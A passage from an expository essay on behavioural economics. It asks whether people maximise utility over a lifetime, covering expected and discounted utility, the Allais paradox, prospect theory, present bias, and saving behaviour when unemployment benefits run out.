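# Are people long-horizon utility maximisers? The evidence from behaviour, cultures and evolution, and what it implies for artificial agents

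## What would it mean to maximise utility over a whole life?

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is according to the agent making the choice. An agent maximises utility when it takes the available action that scores highest. Economists use such agents to model saving, schooling and retirement. Philosophers use them to work out what rational choice requires, and much writing on artificial intelligence also starts from them. In the most ambitious version, the agent is a long-horizon maximiser, which chooses each action for its expected effect on total utility over its whole life or longer. A person who did this would use the same test to choose a career, a pension and this evening's dinner.

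Testing whether people maximise utility over a whole life requires a version of the idea that their behaviour could contradict. The usual version combines a theory of choice under uncertainty, published in 1944, with a formula for choice over time, published in 1937.

### Expected utility

Most actions have uncertain outcomes, so the agent needs a way to score them. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If an action has a 3/4 chance of an outcome worth 8 and a 1/4 chance of an outcome worth 0, its expected utility is 6.

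It is fair to ask where such numbers come from. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took a person's preferences between lotteries as given, and asked what those preferences must be like for a matching set of utilities to exist. Their answer was a set of conditions, or axioms. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) there are four:

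- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person finds at least one of them as good as the other. She is never simply unable to compare them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble giving B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as the same gamble with A in the place of B, whatever C may be.

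The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if each outcome O can be given a number u(O), its utility, such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is Σ pₖ u(Oₖ), where pₖ is the probability of outcome Oₖ. Her preferences determine u except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they can for a temperature scale.

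The encyclopedia illustrates the method with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. We can therefore measure how strongly she prefers one city to another from the gambles she is willing to take. Leonard Savage later extended the approach to cases where the probabilities aren't given, by deriving them from the person's preferences as well.

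The theorem does not require people to do calculations in their heads, and it does not limit what they may want. It also does not refer to time. The outcomes can be holidays or entire lives, and a creature that cared only about the next hour could satisfy all four axioms.

### Discounted utility

For time, economists use a formula from a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. In its modern form it gives the value today of a whole stream of consumption:

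U = Σ dᵗ u(cₜ), with t running from 0 to T

Here t is the number of years from now, and T is the last year the person takes into account, usually the end of her life. cₜ is what she consumes in year t, and u gives the utility she gets from it that year. The discount factor d, normally a little below 1, is how much a benefit a year away counts relative to the same benefit now. It equals 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the yearly discount rate. Because d is raised to the power t, each further year of delay reduces the weight of a benefit by the same proportion.

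Small differences in the discount rate lead to very large differences in the weight given to benefits decades away. A benefit 30 years away keeps about 55% of its weight at a rate of 2% a year, about 6% at 10%, and about 0.04% at 30%.

| Discount rate | Weight after 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| 10% | 39% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 7% | 0.04% | 0.0002% |

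For someone who expected the same utility every year for ever, the 30-year column also shows the share of total discounted utility that lies 30 years or more ahead. At a discount rate of 30%, she could ignore everything after the thirtieth year and lose one part in 2,600 of that total.

A discount rate doesn't show why the future counts for less. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time preference" only for the wish to have utility sooner, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, such as doubt about whether it will arrive. Time preference and other reasons for discounting can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a person with no impatience who faces a 2% risk of death each year will give a benefit 30 years away about 55% of its present weight.

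Together, the two theories define a long-horizon maximiser as an agent that, at every decision, picks the action with the highest expected value of the discounted sum. Suppose someone offers a woman $10,000 in five years in return for $5,000 today. If she valued every dollar equally, she would only need to check whether her discount rate is below about 15%. But an extra dollar matters more in a year when she has less to spend, so under the model she must work out her best consumption plan for the rest of her life, both with the deal and without it, and compare the totals. Frederick and colleagues find this sensible as a standard but suspect that it may be too difficult for people to do.

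The formula also rests on assumptions about taste. Each year's utility depends on that year's consumption alone, so last night's Italian meal should make no difference to whether a person wants Italian or Thai food tonight. The function u is normally the same at 25 and at 75. One discount rate applies to everything; otherwise, as Frederick and colleagues put it, economists would have to speak of "banana time preference" and "vacation time preference". And the rate is the same for every year ahead, which gives the model its best-known property, time consistency: the person holds to her ranking of future options as their dates approach, unless she learns something new. Take a choice between 10 units of utility in year 20 and 12 units in year 21. At a rate of 10% the later option is worth 12/1.1, or about 10.9, as seen from year 20, so she prefers it. Seen from today both options shrink by the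 same further factor, and she prefers it today too. (The rate itself must also stay put. Someone who discounts at 2% this year and at 10% next year will overturn her plans even though her rate is constant on each occasion.)

According to Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson was trying to measure utility and used choice over time as a means to that end. He did not present the formula as a finding about people. He imagined giving a person a sum of money to spend over a fixed period, with interest on whatever remained, and inferring the shape of u from her spending. She would spend at an even pace if the interest rate equalled her discount rate, so an experimenter could find her discount rate by varying the interest rate until her spending was constant. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted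 sum of utility, but economists adopted the formula anyway. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest, and note that no body of evidence supported it at the time.

### Four claims that come apart

Someone who calls people long-term maximisers may mean that their choices are consistent, that their discount rate is low, that their planning horizon is long, or that they hold long-range goals. The planning horizon is how far ahead a person looks when deciding, whatever her discount rate. A long-range goal is an end that a person holds and acts on, and that would be fulfilled at least ten years ahead. Ten years is a working threshold, and the exact figure doesn't matter. Writers often confuse these claims, but each can be true of a person while the others are false.

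A man with a steady discount rate of 30% a year fits the formula perfectly if he never reverses a plan and his choices between gambles obey every axiom. Yet he gives almost no weight to a comfortable old age thirty years away, so he spends what he earns and lives much as he would if he expected to die within fifteen years.

People can also have a low discount rate over long delays and still be inconsistent. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need after various delays for it to be worth as much to them as $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. Frederick and colleagues calculate that these answers imply yearly discount rates of 345% for the first month, 100% for the rest of the first year, and only 7.7% between the first year and the tenth. The exact figures deserve little trust, because the questions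 were hypothetical and the sums were small. But someone whose discount rate really fell with delay in this way would make patient plans for the distant future and drop them as the date came near, which economists call present bias.

Planning far ahead is also different from caring about the distant future. An actuary who smokes may know exactly how cigarettes affect life expectancy and may have thought carefully about her seventies. Her planning horizon is fifty years, but if she discounts the future at 30%, she will smoke anyway. Her neighbour would happily give up a pleasure today for an equal one in old age, but he plans only a week at a time and never thinks about old age. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk described this kind of case in 1889, when he wrote of future wants "that never come to mind at all". Neither the actuary nor the neighbour saves, so they could not be distinguished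 by their bank balances. They might respond differently to a pension statement, which could change the neighbour's behaviour by showing him a shortfall he had never considered, whereas the actuary would already know about hers and have decided to disregard it.

A person can have a long-range goal without any of the other three. An emigrant might plan to build a house in his home village and retire there in twenty years, and send money to his brother every month, but otherwise live from week to week, borrow at ruinous rates for a wedding, and break most of his resolutions. He has a long-range goal in the full sense, since he holds it and acts on it, but he does not weigh the rest of his life against it. A clerk who discounts the future at 2%, has projected her income to the age of ninety, and saves so that each year will be about as comfortable as the last is close to the ideal of the life-cycle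 model, the economists' account of how people spread consumption over a lifetime. Yet she may not be working towards any distant goal.

So evidence for one claim should not count as evidence for the rest. A laboratory test of consistency is weak evidence about whether people have purposes that span decades, and people throughout a society might build for their grandchildren and still be poor maximisers.

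### When the model rules nothing out

Anyone can be described as maximising utility over a whole life if we choose the utility function to fit what they did. We can give a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which a man acts exactly as he actually did, in the same circumstances, and 0 to every other history. He has then maximised his utility, as he would have whatever he had done, and the same method works for a sleepwalker or a falling stone.

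Less blatant versions are easy to fall into. Suppose a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Her preferences form a circle, which violates transitivity. Traders could charge her a small fee each time round, the kind of sure loss that coherence arguments rely on. But the circle disappears if "Amsterdam when the alternative is Cardiff" and "Amsterdam when the alternative is Bangkok" count as different outcomes. Sometimes this finer description is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome holds that if the setting changes how a person sees an option, the description of the option should include the setting. If the description may include anything at all, though, no behaviour can violate transitivity.

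The completeness axiom can also become empty. Many economists define preference as whatever a person chooses. People always end up doing one thing or another, so on this definition they can compare everything, and the axiom is true by default. If preference is instead a judgement, a person may be unable to rank two very different lives.

The solution is to restrict what utility may depend on before looking at the behaviour. Samuelson's formula lets utility depend only on consumption and its dates, through one function u and one discount rate ρ. Evidence can therefore contradict it, and Frederick and colleagues conclude that researchers have found almost all of its assumptions to be false in at least some situations. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead ask whether behaviour is close to the best available for a goal that rewards only a few states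 of the world.

A defender of the model can always relax the restriction after a failure by adding habits to u, or the pleasure of anticipation, or a taste for keeping promises. Some of these additions are good psychology and lead to new predictions. But each one allows behaviour that the earlier version ruled out, and a defender who adds one for every awkward result will end up back at the man with a utility of 1 for whatever he did. Anyone who claims that people maximise utility over a lifetime therefore needs to say what the utility comes from, and the claim is more interesting when that answer is narrow.

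### Utility as a description and utility in the brain

Even a well-restricted model leaves it unclear what utility is. The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson (not the Paul Samuelson of the formula) distinguish two notions, which Robson and Robalino (2025) set out in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Representational utility is a way of describing choices. Saying that a shopper maximises it means that her purchases fit a certain pattern, and the number need not exist outside the economist's description. Substantive utility is a level of neural activity that causes the choice. Robson and Larry Samuelson add, more tentatively, that people may also feel this activity as pleasure, which they call hedonic utility.

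The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs only the descriptive notion. Robson and Robalino argue for the substantive one, and their main evidence is a 2014 experiment by William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz. The experimenters offered two monkeys choices between a certain amount of juice and a gamble with even odds of a larger or a smaller amount. They found the certain amount that each monkey treated as equal to each gamble, and used these amounts to draw a utility curve from behaviour alone, much as in the holiday example. The curve also predicted choices between gambles they had not used to build it. Then they gave the monkeys unexpected juice and recorded from neurons that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and learning. The neurons' firing rates rose with the amount of juice, roughly following the utility curve.

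This is good evidence that something like a utility scale can exist in a brain, but much weaker evidence that the scale drives choice in general. Robson and Robalino acknowledge an ongoing dispute over whether dopamine mainly serves learning or mainly reflects wanting, and neuroscientists also disagree about whether brains use a common scale of value for most decisions or make simpler comparisons. The rewards were only sips of juice, and nobody has recorded a neural signal that adds up utility over the remaining decades of a life.

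If utility only describes choices, a person could maximise it over her whole life without ever planning more than a few days ahead, provided her habits happened to produce the right pattern. If utility is a quantity that drives choice, her brain must somehow assign values to distant outcomes, and the brain's limits matter. Robson and Robalino stress that neural signals are noisy, so a brain makes fewer mistakes if its scale of value is most sensitive in the range of outcomes it currently meets, and the scale has to shift when that range does. The same income would then register as more or less utility depending on what the person had recently been used to. Samuelson's u doesn't allow for this, because it assigns the same utility to a given amount of consumption in every year of life.

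## Do people's choices fit a single utility function?

People can maximise utility over a lifetime only if their choices fit some utility function. Economists and psychologists have tested whether they do since the 1950s, usually by offering people gambles or sums of money at different dates. Most people's choices come fairly close to fitting a function that only has to rank the options consistently. But a large share of people depart from the expected utility formula, or from discounting every year at the same rate, and many of them depart in the same direction.

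### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices that still cause trouble for expected utility. A common version in dollars is:

- Option A gives $1 million for certain. Option B gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Option C gives an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing. Option D gives a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

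Many people choose A over B and D over C. A guarantees a million dollars, so even a 1% chance of leaving with nothing seems a bad risk. With C or D they will probably get nothing, and a 10% chance feels much the same as an 11% chance, so they choose D for its far bigger prize of $5 million.

No utility function allows both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who prefers A to B must have

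u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0)

and taking 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

If she also prefers D to C, she must have

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1),

which contradicts the result from her first choice. It makes no difference how much she dislikes risk or how little she would do with the extra $4 million.

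Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, chose A and D himself when he first saw the problem. He then imagined drawing one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

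Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they give no reason to prefer one to the other. On the remaining eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D, as the independence axiom requires. Savage decided he had made a mistake and switched from D to C. His reaction supports expected utility as a standard that a careful person might want to meet, but the theory failed to describe his initial choices, even though he had helped develop it.

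In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put a milder version to 72 people, with hypothetical prizes a little below a typical Israeli family's monthly income. Most people (82%) preferred 2,400 pounds for sure to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400, and 61% made both choices.

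Random slips don't explain this well. If everyone had a stable utility function but sometimes picked the wrong option, with slips equally likely in either direction, both results would move towards 50%. Slips could not turn a large majority for the safer option into a large majority for the riskier one.

A defender can instead say that ending up with nothing is worse for someone who turned down a certain million, because she will regret it. That may well be true, but it removes the contradiction only by counting the rejected option as part of the outcome, as in the example of the traveller and Amsterdam.

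### Small gambles and large ones

Expected utility theory can explain caution about money only by assuming that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, so a possible loss outweighs an equal gain. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this assumption can't explain why many people turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110.

Suppose a woman would refuse this gamble however rich or poor she was. Her refusal means gaining $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would take away. So the dollars she could gain are worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as the dollars she could lose. Since each dollar is worth less than the last, the top dollar of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as the bottom one. She would refuse at every level of wealth, so the same is true of the next $210, and the next. An extra dollar is therefore worth at most 39%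 as much to her once she is $2,100 richer, and less than 0.01% as much once she is $21,000 richer.

These fractions shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. If we choose the units so that her next dollar has a utility of 1, then unlimited wealth would add at most

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310.

In the other direction, the value of a dollar rises by at least a tenth with every $210 she loses. A loss of $1,680, or eight such steps, therefore costs her at least

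210 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,400.

Someone who refused the small gamble because of diminishing utility of wealth would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining a trillion dollars. Rabin's tighter calculation reduces the loss to $1,000. Almost nobody is that cautious, so diminishing utility of wealth cannot explain why people refuse the small gamble.

$100 is a tiny part of what a person will earn and spend over her lifetime. If she cares about her whole life, her utility function is almost a straight line over such a small range, so she should accept the gamble and look for more like it. People who refuse seem to be judging the gamble on its own.

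Abandoning expected utility does not remove the problem, because Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories without the expected utility formula. Another reply, which Schechter (2006) explains in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, comes from the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj. They hold that the absurd result follows only if utility depends on total wealth, and that expected utility of income avoids it. This keeps the formula for laboratory gambles, but the same bank balance can now have a different utility depending on how much of it arrived today, so the person no longer has one scale for ranking whole lives.

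### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky had already found direct evidence that people judge gains and losses rather than final wealth. They asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 pounds and then choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. In this group, 84% took the certain 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. This time 69% gambled. Counting the initial sum, both groups had the same choice between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

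Kahneman and Tversky explained such results with prospect theory, in which the value of a simple gamble is

V = Σ w(pₖ) v(xₖ).

Here xₖ is a gain or loss measured from a reference point, usually what the person has now. The function v gives its value and is steeper for losses than for gains, which they called loss aversion. The function w turns each probability into a weight, giving small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In their 1992 estimates, a 1% chance of a gain has a weight of about 5.5%, and a 99% chance has a weight of about 91%.

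Loss aversion accounts for the small gamble, because losing $100 hurts more than gaining $110 pleases. Probability weighting accounts for the Allais choices, because going from certainty to a 99% chance lowers the weight by about nine percentage points, whereas going from 11% to 10% lowers it by less than one. It also produces what Kahneman and Tversky called the fourfold pattern. People pay more than $2.50 for a 10% chance of winning $25 but less than $22.50 for a 90% chance. With losses, their attitudes to risk reverse. They will pay more than $2.50 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25, but would rather take a 90% chance of losing $25 than pay $22.50 to avoid it.

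The evidence for prospect theory has held up well. In 2020 the psychologist Kai Ruggeri and a large team gave the 1979 choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing little except the currencies. They replicated the results for 94% of the questions and 12 of the 13 theoretical comparisons, though some effects were weaker than in the original. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a later registered replication, also found that people were more cautious about gains (84% of choices) than about losses (56%).

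The pattern does not always hold, though. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* reports that in data from very uncertain periods, people preferred the certain option for losses as well as gains, so the usual switch to gambling on losses largely disappeared.

Someone who followed prospect theory exactly would still be maximising something, but her ranking of the same two futures would change as she got used to a pay rise. A plan for the rest of her life could look best from one reference point and worse from the next, even if she had learnt nothing new about its consequences.

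### Choices over time

Economists usually model present bias with a small change to the discounted utility formula. The change gives an extra weight, β, to everything that is not immediate:

U = u(c₀) + β Σ dᵗ u(cₜ), with t running from 1 to T

When β is 1, this is Samuelson's formula. When β is less than 1, all later benefits lose the same fixed share of their value, in addition to the ordinary steady discount for each period of delay. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

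Suppose a man has a β of 0.8 and a yearly discount factor d of 0.97, and his utility for small sums is proportional to the money. If we offer him $500 now or $550 in a year, the later sum is worth 0.8 × 0.97 × 550, or about $427, to him, so he takes the $500. If we move both payments a year further away, the $500 is worth 0.8 × 0.97 × 500 = $388 to him today and the $550 is worth 0.8 × 0.97² × 550 ≈ $414, so he plans to wait for the larger sum. But after a year the $500 is available immediately and the factor of 0.8 applies only to the $550, so he takes the $500 instead.

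The widest survey of such choices is by Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, with 13,629 participants in 61 countries. The researchers set the smaller sum at about 10% of average monthly household income in each country, which was $500 in the United States. They raised or lowered the later sum to find roughly where each person would switch, and then tested for five anomalies:

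| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Present bias | Prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but $550 in two years to $500 in one |
| Absolute magnitude | Prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but $5,500 in a year to $5,000 now |
| Gain–loss asymmetry | Prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but would rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year |
| Delay–speedup asymmetry | Takes $500 now when waiting a year would add $50, but waits for $550 when getting the money now would cost $50 |
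| Subadditivity | Discounts more over two separate years than over the same two years taken together |

54% of participants showed at least one anomaly, and 33% showed more than one. Gain–loss asymmetry was the most common, appearing in 40.1% of participants. Absolute magnitude appeared in 13.8% and subadditivity in 10.7%. All five anomalies occurred in every country, and differences between countries accounted for only 2% to 8% of the variation in them.

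The other 46% are not all steady discounters. Someone who takes the money now in every question shows no reversal, however impatient they are, and Ruggeri and colleagues found that most of the anomalies were less common where inflation was high. The 54% may also be too high. The sums were hypothetical, and the researchers removed almost half of the original responses, often because people had failed an attention check or rushed. Some careless answers probably remain, and a person who answered two questions by tossing a coin would show any particular reversal a quarter of the time.

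A more basic objection is that people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. Someone who can borrow at 5% should wait for the $550 however impatient she is, because she can borrow against it and spend now. Someone with credit card debt at 20% should take the $500 to pay down the debt, however patient she is. If everyone reasoned like this, we could learn about their interest rates from their answers, but not about how they value the future.

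Mistrust can also produce the same choices as present bias. Suppose a woman has no present bias and a discount factor of 0.97, but believes there is a one in five chance that the payer is a fraud. For her, too, $550 in a year is worth 0.8 × 0.97 × 550, or $427, so she takes the $500 now. If both payments are in the future, both depend on the payer's honesty, and she prefers the $550. Her answers are identical to the present-biased man's. But she is time-consistent, because if the payer arrives after a year with the $500, she will have learnt that he is honest and will still choose to wait.

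These replies could explain much of the steep discounting in money experiments, and some of the present bias. They don't explain the delay–speedup asymmetry, because the two questions offer the same choice in different words: $500 now or $550 in a year. Interest rates and doubts about the payer are the same in both, so no utility function over amounts and dates can fit opposite answers.

Researchers can test present bias better by asking people to plan something other than money, then letting them choose again when the time comes. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger did this in 2015 with students who had to divide tedious work between dates. They found very little present bias in a parallel experiment with money, but considerably more in the decisions about work. So the objection to money experiments was sound, and using work instead strengthened the evidence against the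 standard formula.

### How nearly do choices fit?

So far the evidence comes from questions that researchers designed to catch people out. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) instead gave people ordinary choices and measured how close those choices came to fitting any utility function. Their 1,182 participants came from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant divided points between a blue account and a red account 25 times. At the end the computer chose one round and one account at random, and paid out the points in that account.

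The exchange rate between the accounts changed every round. Suppose that in the first round a woman can have up to 100 blue points, up to 50 red points, or a proportional mixture, and she picks 20 blue and 40 red. In the second round the limits are 50 blue or 100 red, and she picks 40 blue and 20 red. Each choice would have used only 80% of her budget in the other round. So in each round she rejected the allocation she chose in the other, even though she could have had it plus extra points. If she prefers more points to fewer, no utility function fits both choices.

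To calculate a person's consistency score, we cut all their budgets by the same percentage, just enough to remove every contradiction of this kind. The score is the fraction of each budget that remains. In the example, the contradiction disappears after a 20% cut, so her score is 0.80. A score of 1 means that some utility function fits every choice exactly.

The Dutch participants scored an average of 0.881. In their online appendix, Choi and colleagues report that 25,000 simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.659, so the real participants were about two thirds of the way from random choice to perfect consistency. About 45% scored above 0.95, a common threshold for treating someone as a utility maximiser, and 23% had no contradictions. Students and staff at Berkeley had done better in an earlier laboratory version, averaging 0.954 over 50 choices.

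This is good evidence that most people's choices are far from arbitrary, and it supports the view that some inconsistency is noise around a stable ranking. The score also seems relevant outside the experiment. Among people who manage their household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth.

However, a high score is easier to get than it sounds. A man who put every point in the blue account, whatever the exchange rate, would score a perfect 1, because his choices would fit a utility function that counted only blue points. To detect such behaviour, Choi and colleagues relied on both accounts being equally likely to pay. In the first round above, 40 blue and 20 red is the same gamble as 20 blue and 40 red but costs less, so choosing the second wastes money even if the woman never contradicts herself. When the researchers counted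 these choices too, the average score fell to 0.733.

Even a perfect score doesn't show that a person maximises expected utility. The test requires only a complete and transitive ranking, not the independence axiom, so a person could pass it and still choose A and D in the Allais problem. Many participants were unusually attracted to allocations that paid the same whichever account won, much as people are attracted to Allais's certain million. The test also took place in one sitting, with small stakes, no losses and no delays, so it could not detect a ranking that changes when the reference point moves or when a payment date gets closer.

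### Are the anomalies just mistakes?

Some economists now think that people make these choices because the questions are hard, and that we can learn little from the results about what people want. To test this, Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, removed the risk from gambles and kept everything else the same. Participants saw, for example, 100 boxes, of which 90 contained $25 and 10 were empty. In one version, the computer would open one box at random and pay what was inside, which is a 90% chance of $25. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, it would pay the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Because the mirror has no risk, a person's attitude to risk can't justify valuing it at anything other than $22.50.

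The 184 people in the main experiment made much the same errors in both versions. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles, and loss aversion about 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more in one version tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed them in the gambles but not in the mirrors. With university students and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern was still 82% as strong in the mirrors, but loss aversion was only 54% as strong.

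Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber reached a similar conclusion by asking people how sure they were that they had made the best decision for themselves. People who were less sure responded less to changes in probability, so their answers clustered towards the middle. This makes them overweight small chances and underweight large ones, as prospect theory describes.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) soon seriously challenged Oprea's experiment in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*. They found that 75% of the participants had made errors on comprehension questions about the task. The other 25% largely valued the mirrors correctly and the gambles as prospect theory predicts. According to the research blog Data Colada, 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent values, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3%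 in earlier studies. Confused people tend to pick values near the middle of the scale, so they overprice a 10% chance and underprice a 90% chance. Their answers then resemble what prospect theory predicts, even if they don't reflect any attitude to risk.

Oprea replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) that the questions were meant to train participants, and that their error rate fell sharply as they went along. Even participants who made no errors on the questions mispriced the mirrors on average, in the direction prospect theory predicts. Both sides can be right about the data, because the median careful participant priced the mirrors correctly, while most of the others erred in the same direction and so shifted the mean.

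A larger study supports the critics on two other patterns. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 4,000 people on caution about small gambles and on the common-ratio effect, a close relative of the Allais paradox. In the common-ratio effect, people typically prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second choice only divides both probabilities by four. Both patterns were strong when there was real risk, and much weaker when there was no risk and people understood this. So these two anomalies probably reflect, at least in part, how people feel about risk. Bernheim and colleagues don't claim more than this, because their checks for misunderstanding missed a substantial share of plainly mistaken choices.

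The same dispute extends to choices over time. Enke, Graeber and Oprea argue that the steep short-run discounting in money experiments is also a mistake. Part of their evidence is that people who discount this way are less confident in their answers. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that low confidence is a sign of a mistake. In their experiments, people often said they were unsure because a gamble might turn out badly, or because they liked both options about equally.

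If the complexity explanation is right, people may have a stable utility function but fail to work out which choices maximise it. That would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to respect their choices or correct them. It would be much weaker support for the claim that people maximise utility over a lifetime. Choosing a career or a pension is much harder than averaging 100 boxes, because the probabilities are unknown and the results may take forty years to arrive, so people who misprice the boxes are unlikely to do better with these choices.

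## Do people plan and save over a whole lifetime?

Saving, unlike Allais's choices, is a decision almost everyone has to make. Economists have worked out in detail how a lifetime maximiser would save, and bank and pension records show what people actually do. The evidence is mixed. Many people fail to prepare for a fall in income that is only months away, yet most American households nearing retirement in 1992 had at least as much wealth as the theory prescribes.

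### The life-cycle model

The economists Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg set out the life-cycle model in 1954. Suppose a woman earns $40,000 a year for 40 years, then lives 20 years in retirement with no income. For simplicity, suppose also that she earns no interest and does not discount the future. An extra dollar is worth less to her in a year when she already spends a lot, so she does best by spending the same amount every year. Her lifetime earnings of $1.6 million have to last 60 years, which allows about $26,700 a year. She therefore saves a third of her pay, retires with about $533,000, and spends the last of it in the year she dies.

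With interest, discounting and uncertainty, the best plan satisfies this condition in every year:

u′(cₜ) = d(1 + r) E[u′(cₜ₊₁)]

Here u′(cₜ) is marginal utility, the extra utility she gets from spending one more dollar this year. If she saves the dollar instead, she will have 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the interest rate. Each of those dollars will add u′(cₜ₊₁) to her utility next year, and she multiplies that by the discount factor d to get its value now. E is the average over everything that might happen in the meantime, weighted by probability. If the left side is larger, she should spend more now, and if the right side is larger, she should save more. When the sides are equal, she can't improve her plan by moving a dollar between the two years.

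Her income does not appear in the condition. It determines how much she can spend over her life, so her spending should change when she learns something new about her lifetime income, not when an expected change arrives. If she hears in January that her pay will fall in July, she should cut her spending a little in January and make no further cut in July.

Economists have known for decades that spending often rises when an expected payment, such as a tax rebate, arrives. The life-cycle model can explain this if people can't borrow. A man who expects a rebate in May may want to spend some of it in April, but if no bank will lend to him, he has to wait. Borrowing limits can't explain why spending would drop when an expected fall in income arrives, though, because people can prepare for that by saving.

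### When unemployment benefit runs out

*Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019) tested this prediction with the bank accounts of about 182,000 American households that received unemployment benefits between 2014 and 2016. In most of the states studied, benefits stopped after six months. Average household income fell to about 83% of its previous level while people received benefits, and to 54% once the benefits ran out.

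Spending on everyday goods and services fell by 6% when people lost their jobs, which is unsurprising, since many did not expect to lose them. While benefits continued, spending fell by less than 1% a month. When benefits ran out, it dropped by 12%, more than in all the previous months of unemployment combined. Grocery spending fell by 16% and medical co-payments by 14%. Spending stayed low for at least five months, so people were not just living on food they had stored.

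Some of the fall in spending may have come from people who had expected to find work before their benefits ended and were surprised to be still unemployed. The chance of finding a job rose from about 19% in the second-to-last month of benefits to 26% in the last, so people who failed to find one did receive some bad news. But Ganong and Noel calculate that the rise would have to be more than twice as large to explain the fall in spending. They also found, in a simulation, that a forward-looking household with no savings and no ability to borrow would still cut its spending gradually before the benefits ended.

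Differences between states support the same conclusion. In Florida, benefits lasted only four months, and spending fell after four months instead of six. In New Jersey, many workers received their last pay cheque and first benefit payment close together, which raised average income by 10% for one month. Spending rose that month and fell the next, even though these workers had just lost their jobs and could expect less money soon.

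Ganong and Noel then looked for the mixture of people that would best reproduce the average path of spending. In the best fit, about a quarter of people had strong present bias and gave all later benefits roughly half the weight of immediate ones. The others looked ahead much as the standard model assumes. This mixture also predicted spending in Florida better than the standard model did, although they had not used Florida to choose it. When they gave everyone the same degree of present bias, the best-fitting degree was zero, because a population of only strongly present-biased people would have cut its spending far more sharply than these households did.

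The figure of a quarter is somewhat uncertain. If households are a mixture of two types, some should have cut their spending by almost the full lost benefit and others by almost nothing. Ganong and Noel looked for these two groups, but monthly spending was too erratic to tell whether they existed.

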